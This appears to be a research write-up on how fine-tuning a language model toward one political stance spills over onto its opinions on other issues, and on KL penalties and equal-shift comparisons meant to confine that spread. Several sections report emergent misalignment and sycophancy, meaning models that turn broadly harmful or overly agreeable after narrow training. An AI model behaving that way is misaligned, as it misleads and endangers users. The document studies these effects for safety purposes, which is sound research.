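# Regularizing opinion fine-tuning toward the original language model

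## How training on one political issue changes a model's other opinions

A large language model is a program that uses billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, to assign a probability to every possible next word of a text. Fine-tuning is a second, shorter round of training in which a developer adjusts a finished model's weights to make the desired answers to a set of questions more probable. The set can contain anything from a few dozen to many thousands of questions. Companies use fine-tuning to give a model a house style or specialist knowledge, but it can also change the opinions in the model's answers.

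A model's stance is the position its answers express on an issue, usually scored from left to right or from disagree to agree. Suppose a developer wants to change only the model's stance on taxation. Taxation is the trained issue, and the change in the model's answers about it is the intended shift. Any change in its answers on other issues, such as policing or abortion, is spillover. The baseline for both changes is the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before fine-tuning.

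Spillover onto other issues can be large, sometimes nearly as large as the intended shift. One family of remedies is regularization, which keeps the model near its starting point during training, for example by penalizing changed answers or limiting which weights may move. If the model is being trained on taxation, such a constraint might confine the change to that issue, or it might just weaken the effect of training on every issue, including taxation.

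### Eliciting and scoring a stance

Researchers measure a model's stance by asking it questions and converting the answers into a number. In a forced-choice test, the model must pick one of a few fixed options, and a program counts the picks. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) used 1,221 floor votes from the US Congress, asking each model how it would vote as a member. The models were moderate on partisan issues but liberal on civil rights and social justice. A single left-right score can therefore hide differences between issues, even before fine-tuning.

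A rating scale instead measures the degree of agreement. The Political Compass Test, a popular example, has 62 statements and converts the responses into an economic and a social score, each between −10 and +10. The test is convenient, but its results are rather fragile. In *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025) gave it to four open models under ten differently worded prompts, and the wording alone significantly changed the economic scores.

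Free text comes closest to what a user would see. The model writes a short answer, and a second language model, the judge, grades its political leaning. The judge may react to partisan vocabulary even when the model's position has hardly changed. Results that hold across more than one format are more reliable.

### From one topic to the others

*How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2024) reported an early and influential test. It introduced IdeoINST, a dataset of about 6,000 questions on six topics: crime and guns, economy and inequality, gender and sexuality, immigration, race, and science. The researchers started with survey questions from the Pew Research Center and had OpenAI's GPT-4 write more, along with one left-leaning and one right-leaning answer to each. *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization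 in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which reused the dataset, includes an example question about whether the criminal justice system treats black people less fairly than white people. The left-leaning answer cites arrest rates and sentencing as signs of systemic bias, while the right-leaning answer says each case should be judged on its own evidence.

That example sits under crime and is plainly also about race, which would make "spillover" from crime to race rather unsurprising. Chen and colleagues guarded against this by removing from each training set every question that a model judged relevant to another topic. They then fine-tuned two models, Meta's Llama-2-7B and OpenAI's GPT-3.5, on about 1,000 answers from one topic and one side, and scored the results on all six topics. GPT-4 labeled each answer, and the score was

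S = (share of answers labeled right) − (share labeled left),

which runs from −1 to 1. Subtracting the reference model's score from the fine-tuned model's gives the intended shift when the test topic is the trained one, and spillover when it is any other.

GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-7B both shifted on most topics toward the political leaning of their training data. Training GPT-3.5 on right-leaning answers about race, for instance, made it strongly right-leaning on science. Some shifts approached 2, the full width of the scale. For Llama-2-7B, 100 examples about gender were enough to firmly move its stance on the economy and on race. The effect was less symmetrical on immigration, where 100 left-leaning examples moved a roughly neutral score to about −0.7 and 100 right-leaning examples did almost nothing. Mixing 1,000 partisan examples with about fifty times as many general-purpose instructions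 still produced a substantial shift.

The measured shifts may be overstated for two reasons. The prompt template asked for a response reflecting "a distinct political ideology", which put the models under some pressure to take a side. GPT-4 also both wrote the training answers and graded the results, so it might have recognized its own partisan phrasing. Chen and colleagues checked the second concern with the Political Compass Test, using the test's own scoring. Leftward training moved both models toward the libertarian left and rightward training moved them toward the authoritarian right, whichever topic they were trained on. Grading with a different model, Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, showed the same pattern. Zhang and colleagues later found that training on one topic also shifted opinions on others in four newer models, and linked this to "general political neurons", internal units that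 affect the stance on every topic.

### Two hundred answers about economics

GPT-4 wrote the IdeoINST answers to take a side on contested political questions, though without party labels. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, asked whether much drier material would have the same effect. They wrote 200 economics questions and gave each a right-leaning, a left-leaning and a balanced answer, all in academic prose. For a question about the best tax base, the right-leaning answer emphasizes the damage that taxes on capital do to investment and favors taxing consumption. The left-leaning answer describes taxes on capital income and wealth as essential to a progressive system, and the balanced answer weighs efficiency against equity. None of the data mentions policing or medicine, and all of it passes a content filter.

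They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on each version and had a judge model score answers from 0 (right) to 1 (left). A negative shift here therefore means a move to the right, the reverse of the convention in Chen and colleagues' work. For a prompt p and a subject k, the shift is

Δ_k(p) = s̄_k(p, fine-tuned model) − s̄_k(p, reference model),

where s̄ is the average score over repeated answers. From this they built two measures. Breadth is the range of subjects absent from training on which the average shift differs significantly from zero. Amplification compares fine-tuning with prompting: it is the fine-tuned model's shift minus the shift that appears when the reference model merely sees five of the training examples in its prompt.

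The table shows the intended shift alongside the spillover, averaged over ten subjects that include criminal justice, health, education, the environment and cultural taste. The last column shows results from a follow-up test with diluted data.

| Economics answers used in training | Shift on unseen economics questions | Average shift on ten other subjects | Average on those subjects after mixing in generic data |
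|---|---|---|---|
| Right-leaning | −0.23 | −0.20 | −0.02 |
| Left-leaning | +0.26 | +0.19 | +0.10 |
| Balanced | −0.04 | −0.05 | not tested |

Training the model to lean left or right on economics also shifted its opinions on other issues, by nearly equal amounts in opposite directions. These shifts were almost as large as the change in economics. The right-leaning model moved by −0.32 on criminal justice, which was more than it moved on economics, though the confidence intervals overlap. Opinions on everyday matters such as food and vacation planning shifted less. Scores barely changed on a negative control of 46 prompts about hobbies, games and practical skills, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious, so it is unlikely that fine-tuning of any sort simply disturbs the judge's scores.

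When the models were asked open questions of the form "What do you think about immigrants?", a judge labeled 28% of the right-leaning model's answers extreme, compared with none from the reference model or the balanced model.

Five right-leaning examples in the prompt shifted GPT-4.1's economics answers by −0.22, almost as much as fine-tuning did. The average over the ten other subjects stayed about the same, with criminal justice moving somewhat left and the environment somewhat right, even though the prompt told the model to keep the same perspective "across all topics — not just economics". So GPT-4.1 can express right-leaning economics without a general rightward move, and the rightward spread seen after fine-tuning came from changing the weights. Five left-leaning examples, however, shifted the other subjects by about +0.15, compared with roughly +0.20 for fine-tuning.

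How much a model's other opinions shift depends on the style of the training answers as well as their content. When Graham and colleagues rewrote the right-leaning answers in a chatbot's friendly register but kept the substance, the shift on criminal justice shrank from −0.32 to −0.11. Part of what spreads seems to be a persona, a dry free-market academic who has opinions on other issues too.

Training on the balanced answers moved the model slightly right on all ten subjects, and Graham and colleagues conclude that even balanced economics has right-coded implications relative to GPT-4.1. But the training may simply have removed a slight left lean, since the reference model scored 0.54 on the unseen economics questions and the balanced model scored 0.50, the midpoint. Under either interpretation, the reference model is not neutral, so a constraint that keeps a model close to it also preserves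 its lean.

Two checks that don't rely on a judge support the main result. On 159 forced-choice questions, the right-leaning model picked the left-coded option 23% of the time, the balanced model 60% and the left-leaning model 84%. On 1,506 Pew survey questions, Graham and colleagues measured how much more closely a model's answers resembled those of Democrats than those of Republicans. This gap was 0.047 for the reference model, 0.008 after right-leaning training and 0.072 after left-leaning training. These shifts are in the same directions as the forced-choice results, but they are small.

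The results were weaker and less consistent in the replication on Gemma-3, an open model from Google with 12 billion weights. When a judge scored the responses, the right-leaning data shifted the model by −0.04 and the left-leaning data by +0.09, but the balanced data shifted it by −0.06, further right than the right-leaning data did. In the forced-choice format, the models fell in the expected order. The reference model picked the left-coded option 39% of the time, compared with 21% after right-leaning training, 32% after balanced training and 46% after left-leaning training. Differences of a few hundredths in a single format may therefore be unreliable for comparing regularizers.

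To reduce the spillover, Graham and colleagues also tried training on a mix of the 200 economics answers and 200 generic ones about programming, productivity and everyday how-to questions. The left-leaning model kept about half its spillover and was still significantly shifted on all ten subjects. The right-leaning model kept almost none, with significant shifts only on the environment and on science and technology. Graham and colleagues attribute this difference to GPT-4.1's leftward starting point, arguing that training against an existing lean loses more of its effect when diluted.

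It is hard to tell how well mixing in generic data works as a remedy, because no economics score is reported for the mixed models. The generic data may have confined the right-leaning stance to economics. It may also have made the models much less right-leaning on economics, in which case the spillover shrank only because the fine-tuning had less effect overall.

### Drift without a political direction

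Some changes in a model's political answers are not ideological. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) fine-tuned two versions of Qwen2.5-32B, Alibaba's open model, on about 100 repetitions of the question "What's your favorite sports team?" One version always named a team from the American South, and the other always named a team from a coastal state. Terry predicted that the southern model would become conservative and the coastal model liberal. He then asked both to rate nine political items from 0 to 9, including gay marriage, abortion, gun rights, immigration and the two main parties.

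The reference model put more than 95% of its probability on a single digit for eight of the nine questions. The two fine-tuned models spread their probability much more widely, and on some questions the center of the distribution moved by several points. Contrary to the prediction, the two models shifted in similar ways. Both rated the Second Amendment higher than before, which looks conservative, and both rated abortion higher, which looks liberal.

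Terry suggests that the models may have learned to state opinions in general, since the reference model usually denies having any, while every training example states one bluntly. Some of the change may also reflect damage to the models. When asked to explain an unusual rating, they sometimes contradicted it, said they had meant another number, or produced gibberish, such as an explanation of a 9 for abortion that discussed taco ingredients.

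In a superficially similar experiment on musical taste by Graham and colleagues, a model that preferred country music did move right on criminal justice and education. However, the answers in that experiment also expressed attitudes, such as a remark that country's storytelling feels real in a way hip-hop's does not. A team name alone gives a model much less to generalize from. The two experiments also used different models and training settings, so comparing them doesn't establish what makes drift political.

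Kamal and colleagues fine-tuned four models on four political and four neutral datasets, and the neutral text changed Political Compass scores significantly about as often as the political text did. So when researchers fine-tune a model toward one side only and its answers on other issues change, the change may be a general effect of fine-tuning.

Training two models on the same questions, one toward each side, separates ideological spillover from drift common to both. If their shifts on another issue are Δ_L and Δ_R, half the difference, (Δ_L − Δ_R)/2, estimates the ideological spillover, and the average, (Δ_L + Δ_R)/2, estimates the common drift. Averaged over Graham and colleagues' ten subjects, the ideological spillover is about 0.20 and the common drift is close to zero. In Terry's experiment, the common drift dominates. A regularizer that removed only common drift could look effective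 in a test that trains toward only one side, while leaving the ideological spillover in place.

### Why a change of stance spreads

One reason is that people's opinions are correlated in the text that models learn from. Someone who supports generous welfare programs, for example, is more likely to support strong unions and higher taxes on the rich. A model trained to predict what people write is likely to learn these correlations. Chuang, Nirunwiroj and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Beyond Demographics* with a survey of 564 Americans on 64 controversial statements, which they sorted into nine clusters of beliefs that vary together. They gave a model a respondent's demographic details and opinion on one statement, and asked it to predict the person's opinions on the others. For ChatGPT, the average error on a scale from −3 to 3 fell from 1.70 to 1.34 when the given opinion came from the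 same cluster as the statement being predicted, but only to 1.67 when it came from another cluster.

That supports the idea that models absorb opinions in bundles, though less strongly for politics. In all four models that Chuang and colleagues tested this way, the cluster of partisan issues showed one of the two smallest relative gains, while beliefs about ghosts often showed much larger ones. These results also come from prompting, which doesn't change a model's weights.

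Other work gives more direct evidence that models contain a general political leaning that training could act on. *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (2026) summarizes earlier work in which political perspective corresponds to roughly linear directions in a model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while producing an answer. Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, located one such direction in Llama 3.1 8B using 190,491 tweets by members of Congress. When a Republican tweet is paired with a Democratic one, their positions along this direction correctly show which is which about 94% of the time. Pushing the activations along the direction changed how the model completed sentences on many issues. For example, it completed "Medicare for All would" with praise for equitable coverage when pushed one way, and described a nightmare for taxpayers when pushed the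 other way.

Steering gave only imperfect control over the model's opinions. The model opposed repealing Obamacare whichever way it was steered, and its answers to several prompts kept a partisan slant even after the direction was removed. Tam suggests that partisanship may occupy more than one dimension. The experiment also edits activations by hand, so it shows that a single direction can shift opinions on multiple issues, but not whether fine-tuning on one issue moves the model along that direction.

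The other reason is that ordinary fine-tuning contains nothing to prevent the spread. Training minimizes a loss, which in the standard case is

L(θ) = −Σ log p_θ(y | x),

where θ stands for the weights and the sum runs over the training questions x with their desired answers y. If every x is about economics, answers about policing appear nowhere in the formula. A model that has become right-leaning on economics alone and a model that has become right-leaning on everything can reach exactly the same loss. A toy model with only two parameters, a general leaning and an adjustment for the one issue, already has this ambiguity.

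Fine-tuning on one political issue can fit the training data by changing the model's opinion on that issue alone or by shifting its political opinions in general. The loss doesn't favor either solution, so the result depends on which is easier to reach from the starting weights. If the model already has a general political direction, moving along it may be easier. A regularizer helps only if it penalizes the general solution more than the specific one, and penalizing every change equally may not do that.

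### Evidence from harmful fine-tuning

Few experiments apply these constraints to political stances. Many more apply them to emergent misalignment, which is broadly harmful behavior that appears after fine-tuning on narrowly harmful data. In the original experiment, researchers fine-tuned models on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code, and the models began to give toxic and harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that the effect did not arise from secure code, or from the same kind of insecure code when the requests presented it as educational. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) extended the finding to wrong advice in single fields such as health, law or car maintenance. Every such dataset made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, and subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong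 advice.

These experiments have the same structure as training on a political stance. In both cases, the training data covers one domain, the loss doesn't measure behavior in others, and a general change in the model's character fits the data as well as a change limited to that domain. The experiments are therefore reasonable indirect evidence about how a penalty or a frozen layer affects spillover.

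But harmful traits differ from contested opinions. Developers have already trained their models hard against giving harmful answers, so the reference model rarely gives them, and almost everyone would consider a return to its behavior an improvement. On abortion or taxation, the reference model has its own political lean, spillover can shift its answers in either direction, and people disagree about which answers are better.

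The two traits also respond differently to prompting. When Graham and colleagues put examples of insecure code in GPT-4.1's prompt, the misalignment did not appear. The model's average alignment score over eight test questions was 94 out of 100, against 88 for the fine-tuned model. Their economics examples, by contrast, reproduced nearly the whole intended shift. They suspect that safety training blocks the first effect, and also that bad character is a more surprising thing to infer from bad code. If safety training is the main difference, a penalty could prevent emergent misalignment by keeping that training intact, but still do little about spillover from taxation to policing, which safety training does not block.

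## Telling a confined stance from a weakly trained one

The easiest way to reduce spillover is to train less. A model that has barely moved on taxation will probably have barely moved on policing either, but its new stance is weak rather than confined. Many regularizers slow training, so they can reduce spillover in this trivial way. A regularizer confines a stance only if it produces less spillover than unregularized training does for the same shift on the intended topic.

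### A model with two parameters

Suppose two numbers determine all of a model's political opinions. One, g, is a general leaning that affects every issue. The other, t, affects only the trained issue:

stance on the trained issue = g + t

stance on other issues = g

Both numbers start at zero, which represents the reference model, and the training data call for a stance of 1 on the trained issue. The loss is

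L = ½(1 − g − t)²,

which reaches zero whenever g + t = 1. With g = 0 and t = 1, the new stance is perfectly confined. With g = 1 and t = 0, the model has converted on everything, and the loss is still zero.

Training normally uses gradient descent, which changes each parameter at every step in proportion to how strongly it affects the loss. Here g and t affect the loss equally, so they change by the same amount. They end at g = t = 0.5, where the stance on the trained issue is 1 and the spillover is 0.5.

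The table shows a few steps of this ordinary training, in which each parameter moves by a tenth of the remaining gap at every step. It also shows two variants, one that halves the step size for both parameters and one that keeps the overall speed the same but moves t four times as fast as g.

| Training | Steps | Intended shift | Spillover | Spillover ÷ intended shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2 | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.5 |
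| Ordinary | 4 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 0.5 |
| Half-size steps | 4 | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.5 |
| Slower g, faster t | 4 | 0.59 | 0.12 | 0.2 |

After four steps, the run with half-size steps has about 42% less spillover than the ordinary run. But the ordinary run was in almost the same state after two steps, and the slow run will reach the same end point if it continues. An experimenter who compared the two at step four could therefore mistakenly report a successful defense. Slowing g relative to t, by contrast, lets the model learn the new stance just as quickly with less than half the spillover, and training ends with a spillover of 0.2 instead of 0.5.

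Equal speeds are only a convenient assumption. If the general leaning g moves at speed a and the issue-specific adjustment t at speed b, spillover is always a/(a + b) of the intended shift. In Graham and colleagues' economics experiment, spillover averaged about 0.87 of the intended shift for the right-leaning data and 0.73 for the left-leaning data. To reproduce those figures, g would have to move roughly seven times as fast as t in the first case and three times as fast in the second.

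### Comparing runs at the same shift

In a real model, the ratio of spillover to intended shift may change during training, so the comparison needs a whole curve. Let U(I) be the spillover of an unconstrained run at the moment its intended shift reaches I. If a constrained run has an intended shift of I_c and a spillover of O_c, the effect of the constraint is

C = O_c − U(I_c).

When training pushes the scores upward, a C clearly below zero means the constraint confined the stance, and a C near zero means it only weakened the training. C can also be positive, for instance if a constraint slows t more than g. In the toy model, U(I) is half of I, so C is zero for the run with half-size steps and about −0.18 for the run with the slower g.

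Research on image recognition has long used a similar measure. *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (2021) describes "effective robustness", a model's accuracy on unfamiliar data minus the accuracy predicted from its score on familiar data. The prediction comes from a line fitted to many ordinary models, and this line corresponds to U.

To draw U for a political stance, a researcher can save copies of an unconstrained model throughout training, or train several models at different learning rates, which set the size of each training step. The constrained method also needs a curve, with one point for each strength of the constraint, because the results can vary widely with the strength. In *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) trained a model on harmful medical advice with a KL penalty,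 a term in the loss that grows as the model's answer probabilities move away from the reference model's. A weak penalty halved harmful answers to general questions and left the harmful medical advice intact. A penalty ten times stronger eliminated the harmful general answers and most of the harmful medical advice. Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues plotted such trade-off curves when they compared defenses against the spread of harmful advice and sycophancy.

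Researchers who study machine unlearning, the removal of chosen knowledge from a trained model, face a similar problem, because one method may remove more of the unwanted knowledge while another does less damage to the rest. In *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2024) equalized the damage before comparing how much each model had forgotten. They averaged each model's weights from before and after unlearning, adjusting the proportions until the models performed equally well on the knowledge they were supposed to keep. One method had looked better at removal and another at retention, but after this adjustment the second was better overall.

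The same trick could equalize the intended shift of two politically fine-tuned models. In the toy model, taking 60% of the ordinary run's total change gives an intended shift of 0.6 and a spillover of 0.3, exactly as if the run had stopped there. The behavior of large networks doesn't depend so simply on their weights, so an averaged model might differ from one that had trained for less time.

Kaleem (2026), in *Compared to What?*, instead used checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. For each unlearning method, Kaleem kept the earliest checkpoint that gave the forgotten answers at most 15% of the time, retained at least 80% of the model's accuracy on other facts, and predicted ordinary text nearly as well as before.

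Taking the earliest qualifying checkpoint would also matter for political stances, because stance scores have a ceiling. Once every answer on the trained issue is as right-leaning as the scale allows, the measured shift stops growing, but further training may still increase the spillover. A constrained model that has only just reached the ceiling would look better than an unconstrained one that reached it much earlier in its training. The condition on ordinary text is also worth copying. Some of the models that Terry trained on sports teams gave gibberish explanations for their political ratings, and matching models on the intended shift alone wouldn't reveal that damage.

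Sometimes no match is possible. Gradient difference, one of the methods Kaleem tested, never met the conditions on either of two small models. Similarly, if a constraint always keeps the model from reaching the desired stance, the training has failed, however low the spillover.

### How closely spillover follows the intended shift

This matters only if spillover grows with the strength of training. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, tested this for 24 nonpartisan traits, including risk-taking, agreeableness, power-seeking and a preference for rule-based ethics. They induced one trait at a time in three models, through prompting, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, and measured how much all the others changed. They excluded runs that failed to change the trait they were meant to induce, 24 out of 240 in the main set.

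Across the successful runs, the average change in the other traits was typically about a quarter of the change in the chosen trait. Stronger changes in the chosen trait tended to come with more spillover, with a rank correlation of 0.45. The relationship is loose, partly because the figure pools different traits, models and training methods, so it would be a poor substitute for a curve drawn for one model and one issue.

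Hunter and colleagues also fine-tuned each model on data designed to elicit no particular trait, and this alone shifted the scores. In Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B, for example, it reduced the model's care for the user by about a third as much as training on the other traits did on average. U(I) therefore need not start at zero, and a run on neutral data can show its starting value.

### The probit line

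Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, measured the unconstrained curve in much more detail for two other traits, unsafe advice and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). For unsafe advice, they trained models on either medical or extreme-sports questions with dangerous answers, such as telling a novice skateboarder to start with stair sets and skip the protective gear. They then tested the models on both domains and on cooking, cybersecurity, home repair and social advice. For sycophancy, they trained models on legal or medical questions and also tested them on finance, security and sports.

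Mukherjee and colleagues used five open models with roughly 7 to 14 billion weights: two from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, Llama-3-8B, OLMo-3-7B and Falcon Mamba-7B, which has a different architecture from the others. In the main experiments, training could affect every layer, either by changing its weights directly or through low-rank adapters, which are small trainable additions to frozen weights. Learning rates ranged from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻², so some models hardly learned the trait and others showed it in nearly every answer. For Qwen2.5-14B, they also varied the number of examples and passes through the data, the batch size and the weight decay. A judge model labeled each answer as showing the trait, not showing it, or incoherent, and they discarded any test in which at least a quarter of the answers were incoherent.

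The result for each domain is the share of answers that show the trait. These rates are awkward to compare because they cannot exceed 100%. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) divides each increase by the room left above the starting rate, so a rise from 90% to 95% counts as half of the possible increase. Mukherjee and colleagues instead used the probit transform, which converts a rate into the point on a standard normal distribution with that share of the distribution below it. A rate of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. The scale stretches near the ends, so going from 98% to 99% covers about as much distance as going from 50% to 60%.

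If k of n answers show the trait, they first compute an adjusted rate,

p = (k + 0.5)/(n + 1),

because the transform would otherwise send rates of 0% and 100% to infinity. They then fit a straight line,

Φ⁻¹(p_other) ≈ α + β Φ⁻¹(p_trained),

where Φ⁻¹ is the probit transform, p_trained is the rate in the trained domain and p_other is the rate in another domain. The slope β and the intercept α are specific to each pair of domains. This is the probit line.

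Mukherjee and colleagues pooled the runs from all five models for 14 pairs of domains, and for each pair the line accounted for at least 90% of the variation in the transformed other-domain rates (R² ≥ 0.9). Knowing how often a model gave unsafe medical advice was nearly enough to predict how often it gave unsafe home-repair advice, regardless of the model or its training.

The line was less accurate for models that had not contributed to it. When Mukherjee and colleagues fitted it to four models and predicted the fifth, the median R² across domain pairs was 0.67 for unsafe advice and 0.94 for sycophancy. An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than always guessing the fifth model's average. Seven of the 50 tests on unsafe advice scored below zero. The typical error was about 10 percentage points for both traits.

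An error of 10 points could easily hide a regularizer's effect or be mistaken for one. It is safer to judge a constraint on one model using a line fitted to unconstrained runs of that same model, because the slope also differs between models. When the models were trained on extreme sports and tested on medical advice, OLMo-3 had a slope of 0.16, while the other four ranged from 0.39 to 0.66.

### Moving along the line and leaving it

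Changing the learning rate, the length of training or the weight decay mostly moved a model along its line. These changes reduced transfer to other domains mainly by reducing how much of the trait the model learned in the trained domain. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) had found the same with image classifiers in *Accuracy on the Line*, whose framework Mukherjee and colleagues adapted. Regularization, early stopping and smaller training sets all moved a classifier along the line without changing the line.

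A made-up case shows how misleading this could be. Suppose the line has an intercept of −0.3 and a slope of 0.6, and ordinary fine-tuning produces a trained-domain rate of 80%, which is a probit score of 0.84. The line then gives −0.3 + 0.6 × 0.84 = 0.20 for the other domain, or a rate of 58%. If a regularizer cuts the trained-domain rate to 50%, the line gives 38% for the other domain. The regularizer appears to have removed a third of the unwanted behavior there, but a lower learning rate that cut the trained-domain rate to 50% would have done the same.

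To confine the trait, a constraint would have to change the line itself. The next table compares the original line with one that has half the slope and one that has a lower intercept.

| Rate in the trained domain | Original line (α = −0.3, β = 0.6) | Half the slope (α = −0.3, β = 0.3) | Lower intercept (α = −0.8, β = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 58% | 48% | 38% |
| 50% | 38% | 38% | 21% |
| 20% | 21% | 29% | 10% |

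Halving the slope reduces transfer when the trained-domain rate is above 50%, has no effect at 50%, where the probit score is zero, and increases transfer below 50%. Lowering the intercept reduces transfer at every rate. A shallower slope is therefore not enough to show that a constraint works. The comparison has to use predicted or observed rates at the same level of learning, preferably one at which the model has clearly acquired the trait.

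Mukherjee and colleagues made such a comparison for training only the last few layers of a model instead of the first few, an intervention that did change the slope for unsafe advice. They paired runs with the same settings apart from the learning rate and with trained-domain rates within two percentage points of each other. Across all pairs, training the last layers lowered the other-domain rate by a median of only 2 points, because many of the models had hardly learned the trait and there was little transfer to prevent. Among pairs where both models gave unsafe answers at least half the time in the trained domain, the median reduction was 28 points.

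The evidence on regularization is narrower. Across weight-decay settings from 0 to 0.1, the slope for any one pair of domains varied by at most 0.13, and the rank of the low-rank adapters made similarly little difference. But weight decay pulls weights toward zero, not toward their values in the reference model, and it was very weak in these experiments. The optimizer, AdamW, shrinks each weight at every step by a fraction equal to the learning rate times the decay setting. Over the 128 steps of the standard run (2,048 examples in batches of 16), at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, even the strongest setting would have shrunk the weights by about 0.1% in total.

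The stable slope is weak evidence about penalties strong enough to hold a model near its starting point, and none of the runs used a KL penalty. A KL penalty might also just move models along the line. But unlike weight decay and the learning rate, it acts directly on the model's answers, and its effect could depend on which questions it covers.

### From unsafe advice to political stances

No one has yet shown that political stances follow a probit line. Unsafe advice, which safety training works against, is a rather different trait. Sycophancy may be closer to political stances in how widely it spreads. In Mukherjee and colleagues' experiments, its rates were similar in trained and untrained domains, whether they trained the first layers or the last. In GPT-4.1, spillover from economics was also nearly as large as the intended shift. The scales are too different for a firm comparison, but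 a method that confines unsafe advice could well fail on politics.

The line may not be straight. Miller and colleagues found exceptions, the most striking in a test on images of tissue from breast cancer patients. Models with 95% accuracy on images from familiar hospitals ranged from about 50% to 95% on images from a new one. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) found that the relationship stays curved after the probit transform when the data contain spurious correlations, where a feature predicts the right answer in some of the data but not in general. A general political leaning resembles such a feature, since it predicts the desired answers on the trained issue but the wrong ones elsewhere. The equal-shift comparison still works with a curve, but needs enough unconstrained runs to trace it.

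A forced-choice test gives a rate, such as the share of left-coded options a model picks, so a researcher could apply the probit transform to it directly. Judges' scores for free text are averages on a scale, so a plain plot of spillover against intended shift is simpler.

Rates also depend heavily on the judge. Mukherjee and colleagues graded about 547,000 answers to medical and home-repair questions under two sets of instructions. They labeled 25.4% of the answers unsafe under their own instructions, but only 4.3% misaligned under those from the original work on emergent misalignment. The line remained despite the change, and for medical training and home-repair testing, its slope stayed between 0.56 and 0.70 across three combinations of judge and instructions.

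Using the same judge for every run removes part of this problem, but perhaps not all. A penalty that keeps a model's answers close to the reference model's may preserve the original wording more than the original position. A judge that reacts to partisan vocabulary would then underestimate the shift on every issue, possibly by different amounts. Forced-choice questions on both the trained issue and the others would help catch this, because the option a model picks doesn't depend on its prose style.

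## KL penalties on the trained issue

The most direct way to keep a model near its starting point is to penalize changes in its answers. A KL penalty does this using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another and is zero when the two are identical.

The simplest KL penalty compares the fine-tuned and original models on the training questions, so it needs no extra data. But if the trained issue is taxation, it penalizes changed answers about taxation, which is the change the developer wants. It affects answers about policing or abortion only indirectly.

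### The loss, step by step

The loss is

L(θ) = cross-entropy + λ × (KL divergence between the model and the reference model).

Cross-entropy is the ordinary fine-tuning loss. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty, and λ = 0 gives ordinary fine-tuning.

Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and both terms of the loss use token probabilities. One training step goes as follows:

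1. The training program feeds the model a question together with its desired answer. At each position in the answer, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next.
2. The program takes the probabilities of the tokens that really do come next and averages their negative logarithms. This is the cross-entropy.
3. The program feeds the same text to the reference model and records its probabilities.
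4. At each position, the program calculates the KL divergence between the two sets of probabilities. It combines these values, multiplies the result by λ and adds it to the cross-entropy.
5. The program adjusts the trainable weights slightly to reduce the total. The reference model stays as it was.

Step 3 would normally require a second model in memory. Kaczér and colleagues avoided this by training low-rank adapters, which leave the original weights unchanged. Switching the adapter off restores the reference model, so one extra pass through the same network gives the reference probabilities.

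At the first step, the model being fine-tuned is identical to the original, so the KL penalty has no effect. It begins to counteract the fine-tuning only after the answers have started to change.

The idea predates chatbots and was used in speech recognition by 2013. *KL-Divergence Regularized Deep Neural Network Adaptation For Improved Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2013) used a KL term to keep an adapted speech recognizer close to the original, mainly because small sets of new recordings made adaptation difficult. *Learning without Forgetting* (Li and Hoiem, 2016) did something similar with image classifiers. Li and Hoiem recorded the original network's responses to the new training images, then trained the network on a new task while holding its old-task responses to those images fixed. They warned that the new images might represent the old tasks poorly,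 but the method preserved much of the old performance in their experiments.

However, Li and Hoiem's networks had separate outputs for the old and new tasks, so preserving the old responses did not directly conflict with the new labels. A language model uses the same outputs for every task, so on a question about taxation, the cross-entropy raises the probability of a right-leaning answer and the penalty lowers it.

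### Where the penalty stops the training

For one direction of the KL divergence, a little algebra gives the exact end point. Take a question with a few fixed options. Let q_i be the share of training answers that pick option i, p0_i the reference model's probability for it, and p_i the trained model's. With the penalty KL(reference, model), the loss is

−Σ q_i log p_i + λ Σ p0_i log(p0_i / p_i).

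The terms in log p0_i are constant, because the reference model doesn't change. That leaves

−Σ (q_i + λ p0_i) log p_i,

which is just a cross-entropy with a different target. A cross-entropy is smallest when the model's probabilities are proportional to the target, and the weights q_i + λ p0_i add up to 1 + λ, so the optimum is

p_i = (q_i + λ p0_i) / (1 + λ).

The penalty therefore has the same effect as mixing the reference model's opinions into the training data. Suppose the reference model picks the right-leaning option with probability 0.1 and the training answers always pick it, so q = 1. Training without the penalty pushes the probability toward 1. With λ = 0.1 the probability stops at 1.01/1.1, or 0.92, and with λ = 1 it stops at 1.1/2, or 0.55. Starting from 0.001 instead of 0.1 would lower these end points only slightly, to 0.91 and 0.50.

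In free text the limit applies at every token, so its effects accumulate. If an answer has to depart from the reference model's usual output at ten points, and does so with probability 0.92 at each, it will depart at all ten only about 43% of the time.

*Stabilizing LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning via Explicit Distributional Control* (2026) uses a target of the same form, but mixes in the model's current probabilities instead of the original ones. This limits the change in each round of training, but not the total change over many rounds. With an equal mix, for example, a probability of 0.1 would rise to 0.55, then 0.78, then 0.89.

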